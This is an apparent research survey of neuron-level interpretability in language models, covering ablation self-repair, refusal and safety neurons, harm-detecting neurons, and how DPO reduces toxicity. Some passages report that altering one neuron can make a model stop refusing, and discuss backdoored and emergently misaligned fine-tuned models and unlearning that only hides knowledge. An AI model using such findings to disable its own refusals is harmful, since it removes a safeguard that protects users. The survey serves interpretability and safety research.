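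Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation by changing their own output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the answer's lost score. For example, if a layer adds 2 points to the score of "baseball", replacing its output lowers that score by only about 0.6.

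This model was trained without dropout, which would have been the obvious explanation for its backups. Dropout randomly switches units off during training, so a network performs better if it has backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found compensation when single attention heads were switched off, on ordinary text and in several model families. The compensation was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later layers could restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

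Some of this "self-repair" comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream's vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and the head supplied 0.5 of it. Removing the head should leave 9.5, but if normalisation then enlarges the scores by 2%, the result is 9.69. More than a third of the 0.5 drop has been recovered without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's score, although the head had been helping to predict that token.

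Another part comes from neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly argues that what looks like repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model, not from a backup that takes over when the head is removed.

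These measurements concern attention heads and whole layers. A single MLP neuron usually contributes much less, so later layers may have less to compensate for, but they can also mask a small effect more easily.

### Why a positive result does not prove specificity

An ablation that reduces refusals may have damaged the model in general. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a few critical neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities, while masking 1,000 random units elsewhere in the MLP or attention layers caused only moderate changes. Ablating one of these critical neurons would reduce refusals, but it would also reduce coherent abuse and the model's other coherent output.

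An intervention can also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common methods do this, and that it can happen even when each individual value is normal. Suppose a model has two activations, and its natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove a version of this for nearly all shapes. The unnatural state may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses.

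Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such a route. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but became active when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them. A standard check, which measures how far the altered vector is from natural ones, did worse than guessing when the task was to choose between "he" and "she", with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46.

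In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons going outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test, in which researchers trained a direction to change the model's answer while excluding the part of the activations that carried the information. Ordinary ablations therefore seem less risky than interventions optimised to succeed. However, the experiments altered the residual stream, not single MLP neurons.

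### How hard is a push?

Forcing a neuron on raises a further problem, because a number like "activation 50" means little without knowing the neuron. It might be a small push for a neuron with a short output vector and an enormous one for a neuron with a long output vector. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes measuring a push by its size relative to the residual stream:

`g = length of the vector added / length of the residual-stream vector`

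Normalisation then discards the overall length and keeps the direction. A neuron's output vector is usually almost perpendicular to the residual stream, so after the push the cosine of the angle between them is:

`cosine = g / √(1 + g²)`

A cosine of 0 means the stream has no component along the neuron's output vector, and a cosine of 1 means it points in exactly the same direction as that vector. A push with g = 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.45, and one with g = 1.25 gives 0.78.

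Liu pushed random neurons in eight models until the output degenerated into repetition or scrambled text. In seven, this happened at an average g between 1.37 and 1.79. In Gemma-3-4B it happened at 0.31, probably because almost all of that model's residual stream lies along a single dimension. A push that is moderate in one model can therefore make another model's output degenerate. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B seemed only to break the output at a fixed push size, but smaller pushes, scaled to the residual stream, changed the model's behaviour while the text stayed coherent.

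Pushing a neuron in layer 19 of the same model gives a clean result. At a g of about 0.3, the model starts to multiply when asked to add, and its output does not collapse until g is about 1.5. This is easy to score because arithmetic problems have exact answers. The push is enough to change the operation, but this doesn't show that the neuron normally determines whether the model adds or multiplies.

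### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, shows how often large pushes produce striking behaviour. It pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons by itself, once up and once down, and asked the model "Who are you?" The model normally answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

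They set each push by adding a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, starting at g = 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. If the output vector is perpendicular to the stream, a push with g = 1.25 accounts for 61% of the new vector's squared length, so one neuron contributes more than everything else the model has computed up to that point. This setting is also close to 1.37, the average level at which random neurons made the smaller Qwen3-4B collapse in Liu's tests. The whole project took 1,891,603 replies, and each push allowed at most three retries, so at least 38% of the first attempts must have been incoherent.

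Some neurons may have produced a persona in both directions, so the 34,220 replies came from between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons, or 3.9% to 7.7% of the total. That is probably too many for all of them to normally encode the model's identity. More likely, a large push in any of many directions can disrupt the usual answer, and the model then produces other grammatical text.

If a researcher picks 20 neurons at random and pushes each in both directions, then even at the lower rate of 3.9% she has a 55% chance of finding at least one that gives Qwen a new identity. So if pushing a candidate neuron hard produces the behaviour she was looking for, that is weak evidence that the neuron carries the behaviour in normal use.

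The argument has limits. About 96% of the replies did not claim a new identity, so pushing a neuron does not always produce a persona. A persona is also more informative if it matches the texts that the neuron responds to. If neuron 271 responded to texts about smallpox, the virus reply would be decent evidence of what the neuron represents. Other behaviours will have their own base rates, which could be much higher or lower than 3.9%.

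The *Neuron Persona Library* used one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. Strong pushes also make the output unstable. About a third of replies changed when the same prompt ran in a different batch, which alters only rounding errors. The *Neuron Persona Library* reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, and 536 (92%) reproduced. Less clear personas might reproduce less often. These limits don't change the conclusion much, because even half as many personas would mean thousands of neurons.

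### The controls a convincing test needs

Suppose again that forcing neuron 7,041 to 2.4 makes the chat model refuse to give a pancake recipe. The most direct control is to apply the same kind of intervention to random neurons. The researcher could test 100 from the same layer, one at a time. If neuron 7,041 causes more refusals than any of the 100, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. For an ablation, the random neurons should be about as active as the candidate, because removing a neuron that was already near zero changes almost nothing.

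The pushes must also match in size. Setting every neuron to 2.4 would push those with long output vectors much harder, so she should choose each activation to give the same g. Ideally, she would test a range of sizes, from no visible effect to the point where the text breaks down, and report the effect at each size. A neuron that causes refusals well before the text breaks down is more interesting than one that causes them only just before it does.

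To detect general damage, a researcher should measure perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on an unrelated task such as arithmetic while the neuron is ablated or forced on. If refusals fall from 98% to 40% and arithmetic accuracy falls from 90% to 35%, the neuron is probably not specific to refusal. If arithmetic accuracy stays at 90%, general damage is a much less likely explanation for the drop in refusals.

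She also needs to test many prompts, not just the one about pancakes. They should cover different subjects and wordings, and none should have been used to find the neuron. Some should be requests where the behaviour ought to stay the same, such as harmful requests that the model already refuses. Repeating the runs in different batches would show whether rounding errors affect the result.

Finally, she should compare the forced value with the neuron's natural range. If its activation lies between −1 and 3 on 99% of ordinary tokens, then 2.4 is a value the rest of the model regularly receives. If refusals appear only at 40, the experiment shows the effect of adding far more of the neuron's output vector than usual, which may have little to do with the neuron's normal role.

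Setting one neuron to a value it normally takes can still create an unnatural combination with the others. As a further check, Liu and Chen propose repeating the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally. If the refusal disappears, it depended on activity that doesn't occur in normal refusals. This check worked well when their hidden pathways drove neurons outside their usual ranges. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, a case they describe as unsolved.

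## Do neurons track harmful requests and refusal, and did they exist before alignment training?

Neuron 7,041, the refusal neuron in the earlier examples, is fictional, but several teams have looked for real ones. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024, later retitled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*), Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for a group of neurons that accounts for the effect of safety training. They first used supervised fine-tuning on conversations to teach the base models Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to answer users, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to teach them to prefer harmless answers. Like reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, but it doesn't need a second model to predict people's preferences.

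### Safety neurons in three models

Chen and colleagues looked for the neurons that the DPO step had changed most. They let the fine-tuned model answer a prompt, then ran both the fine-tuned and the safety-trained model on that same prompt and answer. Because both models process identical text, any difference in a neuron's activation comes from the training and not from the words. The score for each neuron is:

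`change score = √(average over the answer's tokens of (activation in one model − activation in the other)²)`

If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 0 in one model and 1, 4 and 1 in the other, the squared differences are 0, 4 and 1, and the score is about 1.3.

The team tested the top-ranked neurons by copying their activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned model. For each token of an answer, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and recorded these neurons' activations. They then ran the fine-tuned model on the same text, with the recorded values in place of its own, and added the token it chose. A separate model scored each answer for harmfulness. Lower scores mean safer answers, and scores below zero count as harmless.

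Transplanting 20,000 neurons made the fine-tuned models almost as safe as the safety-trained ones. These are the average costs on BeaverTails, a set of prompts for testing safety:

| Model | 20,000 neurons as a share of all | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with transplant | Safety-trained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
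| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues say that the transplant recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. For Gemma, they seem to get this figure by dividing −12.6 by −13.6, which also credits the transplant with safety the fine-tuned model already had. The last column excludes that safety. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the transplant closed between 71% and 82% of the gap. These effects are still large, and the transplant barely changed the models' perplexity on ordinary text.

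Swapping the same number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions, had no effect. This control is weaker than it looks because the selected neurons are by definition those whose activations differ most between the two models, so swapping them changes the model more than swapping random neurons does. The experiment shows that the effect of safety training is concentrated in a few per cent of the neurons, but that is still 20,000 neurons, far more than the single neurons this report is about.

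The neurons also do not appear to be about safety. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the output vectors of the top neurons in Llama 2 by the unembedding matrix, they found tokens related to food, conjunctions such as "and", and closing brackets. They leave open how such neurons make an answer safer.

### Why safety and helpfulness compete

Developers often find that training a model to be harmless makes it less helpful, an effect they call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues propose a neuron-level explanation. They repeated their search after training on seven sets of preferences, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. The neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were similar, while those for the other goals were much less similar.

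About 15,000 of the top neurons were the same for safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of these neurons from a model trained to be helpful into one trained to be harmless. In Llama 2, this raised the harmfulness score of the answers by 9.7 and their helpfulness score by 9.3. Copying in the other direction lowered harmfulness by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. The scores for Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

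The conclusion may be right, but the test is partly biased toward it. The test measured helpfulness on BeaverTails, where many prompts ask for something harmful. Refusing such a prompt is safe but, taken literally, unhelpful, so any change that makes a model refuse more would tend to lower both its harmfulness and helpfulness scores, whichever neurons the change used. Measuring helpfulness on harmless questions would be fairer. If the transplant from the harmless model also worsened answers to cooking questions, for example, that would be the kind of alignment tax developers care about.

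The shared ranking could also be an artifact of the change score, which does not correct for a neuron's usual activation size. Neurons with large activations could therefore rank high after almost any training. The lower similarity with the reasoning rankings is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### One neuron that separates harmful from harmless prompts

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, looked for a single MLP neuron connected with refusal, rather than thousands, in each of seven chat models. Five were from the Qwen3 family (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and two from Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for each model. They also report that intervening on such a neuron could stop a model refusing.

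In all seven models, the chosen neuron's activations on new prompts formed two clearly separate groups, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones. In the search prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron averaged 1.11 on harmful prompts and 0.00 on harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, the averages were −4.41 and −0.23. The sign is negative in four of the seven models, so a search for neurons with high positive activations would have missed those four.

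The neurons respond to more than alarming words. The one in Llama-3.1-8B is active when the user asks how to murder someone but inactive when the user asks where to find "a murder of crows". The one in Qwen3-14B is inactive on a question about killing a process in Ubuntu. These examples are hand-picked, but they are informative because a neuron that responded only to vocabulary would also be active on the harmless questions.

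Kazemi and colleagues ranked individual residual coordinates in the same way and found that they separated harmful from harmless prompts much less well. The values for the two kinds of prompt overlapped almost completely in Qwen3-8B and separated only partly in Llama-3.1-8B. This is expected because the residual stream has no privileged basis. The information is still in the stream, but finding it requires combining many coordinates into a direction.

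The team also measured the neurons' activations on 20,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In four of the Qwen3 models, the strongest activations with the same sign as for harmful prompts were on sexually explicit or age-restricted material. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were on legally regulated content more broadly. The neuron in Llama-3.1-70B responded to words related to organised crime, such as "conspired" and "orchestrated".

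Several of the neurons responded with the opposite sign to content warnings, disclaimers and regulatory language. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the neuron responds with one sign to adult material and with the other to text that warns about it.

### How good is one neuron as a detector?

Any neuron that separates harmful from harmless prompts can also serve as a detector, and using it takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the activation. Kazemi and colleagues tested their seven neurons on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, to test whether models overreact. The team compared the neurons with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content.

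They report recall and precision, which together determine how many prompts of each kind set off the detector. For the Llama-3.1-8B neuron, recall is 0.950, so it caught 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Precision is 0.848, so those 190 made up 84.8% of its alarms. It must have raised 224 alarms, of which 34 were false. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe prompts caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 250) |
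|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.975 | about 167 | about 9 |
| Neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 190 | 34 |
| Neuron in Llama-3.1-70B | 0.906 | 176 | 52 |
| Neuron in Qwen3-32B | 0.906 | 154 | 29 |
| Neuron in Qwen3-14B | 0.906 | 143 | 14 |
| Neuron in Qwen3-8B | 0.902 | 131 | 9 |
| Neuron in Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 150 | 33 |
| Neuron in Qwen3-1.7B | 0.853 | 169 | 63 |

The Llama-3.1-8B neuron performs nearly as well as Llama Guard, the dedicated classifier, but it is clearly the best of the seven. The Qwen3-8B neuron is more typical. It raised about as many false alarms as Llama Guard but caught 131 unsafe prompts, compared with about 167 for Llama Guard.

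Kazemi and colleagues report each neuron's recall and precision at its optimal threshold. If they chose that threshold using the same 450 prompts, the neuron would do somewhat worse on new ones. AUROC is the safer comparison because it doesn't require a threshold.

A bigger problem appears when the detector leaves the test set. In XSTest, 44% of the prompts are unsafe, but in the ordinary use of a chatbot the share is presumably far lower. The share of alarms that are correct depends on it:

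`share of alarms that are correct = R p / (R p + F (1 − p))`

Here `p` is the share of requests that are harmful, `R` is the recall and `F` is the share of harmless requests that are flagged as harmful. For the Llama-3.1-8B neuron, `R` is 0.95 and `F` is 34/250, or 13.6%.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and the neuron flags 95 of them. It also flags 13.6% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or about 13,586. Only 95 of its 13,681 flags are correct, so its precision falls from 84.8% to 0.7%, even though its detection and false alarm rates haven't changed. Llama Guard has a lower false alarm rate, but still only about 2.3% of its flags would be correct.

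This example overstates the rate of false alarms, because XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately confusing and most real requests are nothing like them. If the rate were 1%, about 9% of the alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the neuron could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless request in 1,000. XSTest is too small to measure a rate that low, since even a detector with no false alarms on 250 safe prompts could have a true rate as high as 1.2%.

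Because most of the neuron's alarms are false, blocking every request that activates it would block about 140 harmless requests for each harmful one. Sending those requests to a slower, more accurate classifier is more sensible. The classifier would have to examine only 14% of the traffic, but it would never receive the 5% of harmful requests that don't activate the neuron.

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model's answer would be harmful. After training on BeaverTails, its accuracy on other datasets averaged 79.4%. This figure is not directly comparable with the XSTest results, because a harmful prompt can still get a harmless answer.

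Both teams used labelled examples to find their neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to find neurons without them. They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has just thought of a new kind of misuse, and so has no labelled examples yet, could look through existing descriptions of neurons for one that fits.

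### Detecting harm is different from deciding to refuse

So far "refusal neuron" could mean two things. The neuron might represent that a request is harmful, or it might represent that the model is about to refuse. On most test sets the two go together, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. They come apart only when the model makes a mistake:

| Request | Reply | Neuron that detects harm | Neuron that tracks the decision to refuse |
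|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Active | Active |
| Harmful | Answer | Active | Inactive |
| Harmless | Refusal | Inactive | Active |
| Harmless | Answer | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the two kinds of neuron, and a typical search contains few examples from either row. The second row is also ambiguous. The model may answer a cleverly worded request because it failed to recognise the harm, in which case a harm detector would be inactive too.

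The evidence from Kazemi and colleagues is mixed on whether the neurons detect harmful content or represent a decision to refuse. In the chat models, the neurons are active on the chat template tokens between the user's message and the reply. A decision about the reply could be expected there, but so could a summary of the request. The results on the Pile favour detection, because a passage of explicit fiction activates the neurons strongly even though it contains no request to refuse. Perhaps the simplest reading is that the neurons respond to restricted content and that this response contributes to the chat model's refusals.

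XSTest could help show whether the neurons track harmful requests or refusal. Kazemi and colleagues scored the neurons against each prompt's label, but they could also be scored against the model's replies. If Llama-3.1-8B refused most of the 34 safe prompts that activated its neuron, those activations would be correct predictions of unnecessary refusals rather than false alarms, and the neuron would be tracking the decision to refuse. If the model answered them all, the neuron would be a slightly oversensitive detector of harm. Kazemi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found separate directions in the residual stream for harmfulness and refusal, which gives some reason to expect neurons of both kinds.

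This test needs an accurate record of which replies are refusals, but refusals can be hard to identify because a model may not say it is refusing. When asked for an article arguing that immigrants in the United States hardly pay taxes, the unmodified Qwen3-14B wrote one arguing the opposite. It never used a phrase like "I can't", so a search for such phrases would have counted the reply as compliance.

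Even if a neuron clearly tracks the decision to refuse, it is probably not the only one that does. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two attribution methods for selecting neurons. The methods chose mostly different neurons, but changing either set could make a model refuse requests involving hate and crime while largely preserving its accuracy on harmless tasks. Changing random neurons from the same layers did not have this effect. One method worked better on Llama models and the other on Qwen models. A neuron's high rank for refusal therefore depends partly on the method and the model, and different groups of neurons can produce the same behaviour.

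### Were the neurons there before alignment training?

Alignment training adjusts a base model's weights without adding neurons, so every neuron in the chat model already existed in the base model at the same index. The important questions are whether the neuron already responded to the same texts and whether it already had the same effect on the output.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the first of these in the four Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, for which Alibaba has released base versions. They measured the neuron they had found in each chat model in the matching base model, and it already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones. In three of the base models, it was active on the harmful words in the prompt, and in the fourth, on the first tokens of the continuation. In the chat versions, it was active at the end of the user's turn. Kazemi and colleagues suggest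 that alignment training mostly changes when the neuron is active and what its activity leads to.

The result is probably real, but the harmful and harmless prompts were easy to tell apart. The harmful ones were 100 requests from JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions from Alpaca. Noël found that vocabulary alone separates similar sets almost perfectly, so a base model's neuron that responded to words like "bomb" would also separate these. The researchers also used the lowest activation anywhere in the prompt, and a neuron is more likely to reach an extreme value in a longer prompt. Running the base models on XSTest, or on pairs like the murderer and the crows, would show whether the neuron distinguished harmful intent before alignment training or only harmful subjects.

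Chen and colleagues also conclude that safety neurons are already common in base models, but their training method nearly guarantees this result. They used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a factor by which to multiply each neuron's activation. This can make a neuron more or less influential, but it can't give it new input or output vectors. Chen and colleagues chose the method so that each neuron would keep its meaning and they could compare activations across models. They acknowledge that developers often adjust all the weights, and that the effect of this on safety neurons is unknown.

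Their result shows that a base model contains the parts it needs to become much safer, and that training only has to change how strongly the model uses them. It doesn't show whether ordinary alignment training works this way.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) tested the second sense, the effect on the output, by comparing the base and chat versions of eight Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Both versions contained neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, in similar layers. In the chat models, these neurons influenced whether the model refused. In the base models, changing them altered the topic or wording of the text, but strengthening them did not produce refusals. According to Nous Research's own summary, *Model Neuroscience*, the structure already exists in the base model, and alignment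 training "connects it to a behavioral gate".

The explanation fits the results from Kazemi and colleagues. The base model would already distinguish harmful requests, as it might any difference that helps it predict text, and alignment training would teach it to act on that distinction. However, Herring and colleagues searched each version separately. Two groups of neurons can be in the same layers without sharing any neurons, so finding similar layers is weaker evidence of reuse than following one neuron from the base model to the chat model. Nous Research lists comparing the two kinds of model among its future work, as a way to clarify how these behaviours develop.

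Herring and colleagues found that the base model's own harm-sensitive neurons did not make it refuse, which also appears to conflict with a result from Chen and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues transplanted activations from the safety-trained model into the base model, they closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models' cost scores. The base model's later layers could evidently turn those activations into safer text. The likely reason for the difference is that the transplants carried much more information. At every token, they supplied 20,000 values that the safety-trained model had just computed, including any that encoded how to respond to the request. Herring and colleagues only strengthened or weakened the base model's existing activations. A harmless change of subject also lowers the cost score, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused.

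Recent base models may also have learned alignment behaviours from their pretraining data. Herring and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2.5 base model refused more than a third of their harmful prompts without any intervention. They counted refusals by keyword, so some may not be real, but the smaller Qwen and Llama base models mostly refused far less. Recent web text contains many chatbot conversations, including apologies and refusals, and a base model can learn from them. A neuron in such a model might therefore predate the developer's alignment training and still result from another developer's. A better test would use a base model trained only on text from before chatbots were common, such as one trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020.

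### What other kinds of fine-tuning do to neurons

It would be less surprising for alignment training to reuse existing neurons if fine-tuning generally does so. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models deliberately trained to behave badly. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

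They also examined models that others had trained to "unlearn" hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, so here too, fine-tuning seems to have changed whether the model uses something it already had.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports a related result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It studies features rather than neurons, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations down into many features. The features come from the models before the harmful fine-tuning. Some of them, including ones for villainous characters and gaslighting, became stronger when the fine-tuning made the models misaligned.

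These features existed before the harmful training, but the starting models were "Instruct" versions, which had already had alignment training. The result therefore supports the general idea that fine-tuning strengthens what is already there, but it does not show that the features arose during pretraining. Testing that would require looking for them in the base versions of the same two models, both of which are public.

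## Do neurons track toxicity, sycophancy and hallucination?

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) also found that alignment training leaves many of a model's existing mechanisms in place. The study looked for neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2 Medium, a small base model with 98,304 neurons, and followed them through preference training.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

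Lee and colleagues chose the neurons by their output vectors, not by when the neurons are active. They first trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, using 561,808 labelled comments. It correctly classified 94% of the comments held back from training. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream, and the team picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to that direction.

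The output vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes mostly swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". Neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes milder insults, such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

To test the vectors, the researchers gave the model 1,199 prompts known to draw out toxic text. At every token, they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream. Subtracting neuron 770's output vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to at most about 23.5. In one example, subtracting neuron 770's vector changed the model's continuation of "You are such a piece of" from a swear word to "work".

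Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, using ordinary GPT-2 text as the preferred continuations and toxic text as the rejected ones. DPO makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely than in the original model. This comparison discourages the trained model from drifting far from the original.

DPO training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The toxic neurons kept their output vectors but became less active. Lee and colleagues argue that DPO "bypasses" the toxic regions through many tiny weight changes in earlier layers, which together shift the residual stream so that it no longer activates the toxic neurons.

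They checked this by making seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive to their input. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and perplexity did not rise. The trained model can evidently still produce toxic text through these neurons. This doesn't establish that training made the model less toxic by reducing these neurons' activity, because such a large increase in sensitivity could overwhelm a change that works in some other way.

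### How much of the effect comes from the toxic neurons?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, tested that explanation on the same model. An earlier version of their paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the toxicity reduction to toxic neurons that DPO had dampened. The later version gives 4.9%. Both figures come from measuring how much less each neuron adds along the probe direction after training:

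`reduction_i = (a_i w_i before DPO − a_i w_i after DPO) · p`

Here `a_i` is the neuron's average activation, `w_i` is its output vector, and `p` is the probe direction scaled to length 1. If one unit of activation adds 0.4 along the probe direction, and the activation falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the reduction is 0.12.

The percentages are shares of a gross total. In the first version, the neurons that moved away from toxicity contributed reductions totalling 48.0, and dampened toxic neurons made up 31.8% of that, or about 15.3. Many other neurons moved towards toxicity, so the net reduction was only 7.2. The dampened toxic neurons' contribution was therefore more than twice the net reduction but less than a third of the gross reduction, and neither comparison measures how much less toxic the text became because of them. The 4.9% counts only dampened neurons among the 128 that Lee and colleagues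 picked, so the first version probably used a much broader definition of a toxic neuron.

The rest of the reduction came from tens of thousands of small changes across a majority of the model's neurons. Some toxic neurons became less active, others had activations that became more negative, and neurons whose output vectors point away from toxicity had activations that rose. Negative activations matter because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives small negative values when a neuron is nominally off, so the neuron still adds a little to the residual stream. For example, if a neuron adds −0.3 along the probe direction per unit of activation, it contributes 0.03 towards toxicity at an activation of −0.10, but only 0.018 at −0.06.

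Setting activations directly and scoring the text is a better test, because it measures behaviour. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) did this in four models. Andrew Lee, who led the original study, is a co-author. In each model before DPO, the researchers set the 256 neurons closest to its toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO, then measured toxicity. They repeated this with all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity.

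| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect (%) | All neurons that moved away from toxicity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5 | 0.260 |

The toxic neurons explain a minority of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Their effect is still disproportionate, since 256 neurons are only 0.26% of those in GPT-2 Medium. The last column is less impressive than it looks because it involves more than half of each model's neurons and includes only those that moved in the right direction.

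More convincing evidence for the distributed explanation comes from an edit that uses nothing learned from DPO. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those that promoted toxicity and raising those that opposed it. Toxicity fell to 0.241 in Llama, the same as with DPO, and to 0.125 in Mistral, well below the DPO result. Many small changes can therefore reduce toxicity at least as much as DPO does, without silencing any neuron. The edit also made the models somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

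As Lee and colleagues originally said, DPO spreads its changes over many neurons in earlier layers. They thought these changes worked by keeping the toxic neurons from activating, but most of the effect seems to bypass those neurons.

Developers may still find toxic neurons useful. *SGM* (2025) selects them by AUROC in models that handle both images and text, then dampens them. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 92.9% of its score on a general benchmark afterwards. But like the DPO studies, *SGM* intervenes on a large group of neurons.

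### Sycophancy, and a doubtful 3%

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, including giving biased feedback on a user's work, abandoning an answer when the user asks "are you sure?", adopting the user's stated opinion, and repeating the user's mistakes (*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, 2026). A neuron that correlates with one of these behaviours may not correlate with the others.

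O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by training only the neurons most associated with it. They ran sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers through the models and used existing sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. They then trained a probe to predict sycophancy from these features and mapped its weights back to the models' neurons. They fine-tuned only the neurons with the largest weights, which were 3.2% of neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.

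The training examples paired a leading question with a straightforward answer. In one, the user says an expert panel has linked the German group Die Brücke to Impressionism, and the model should still answer that the group was Expressionist.

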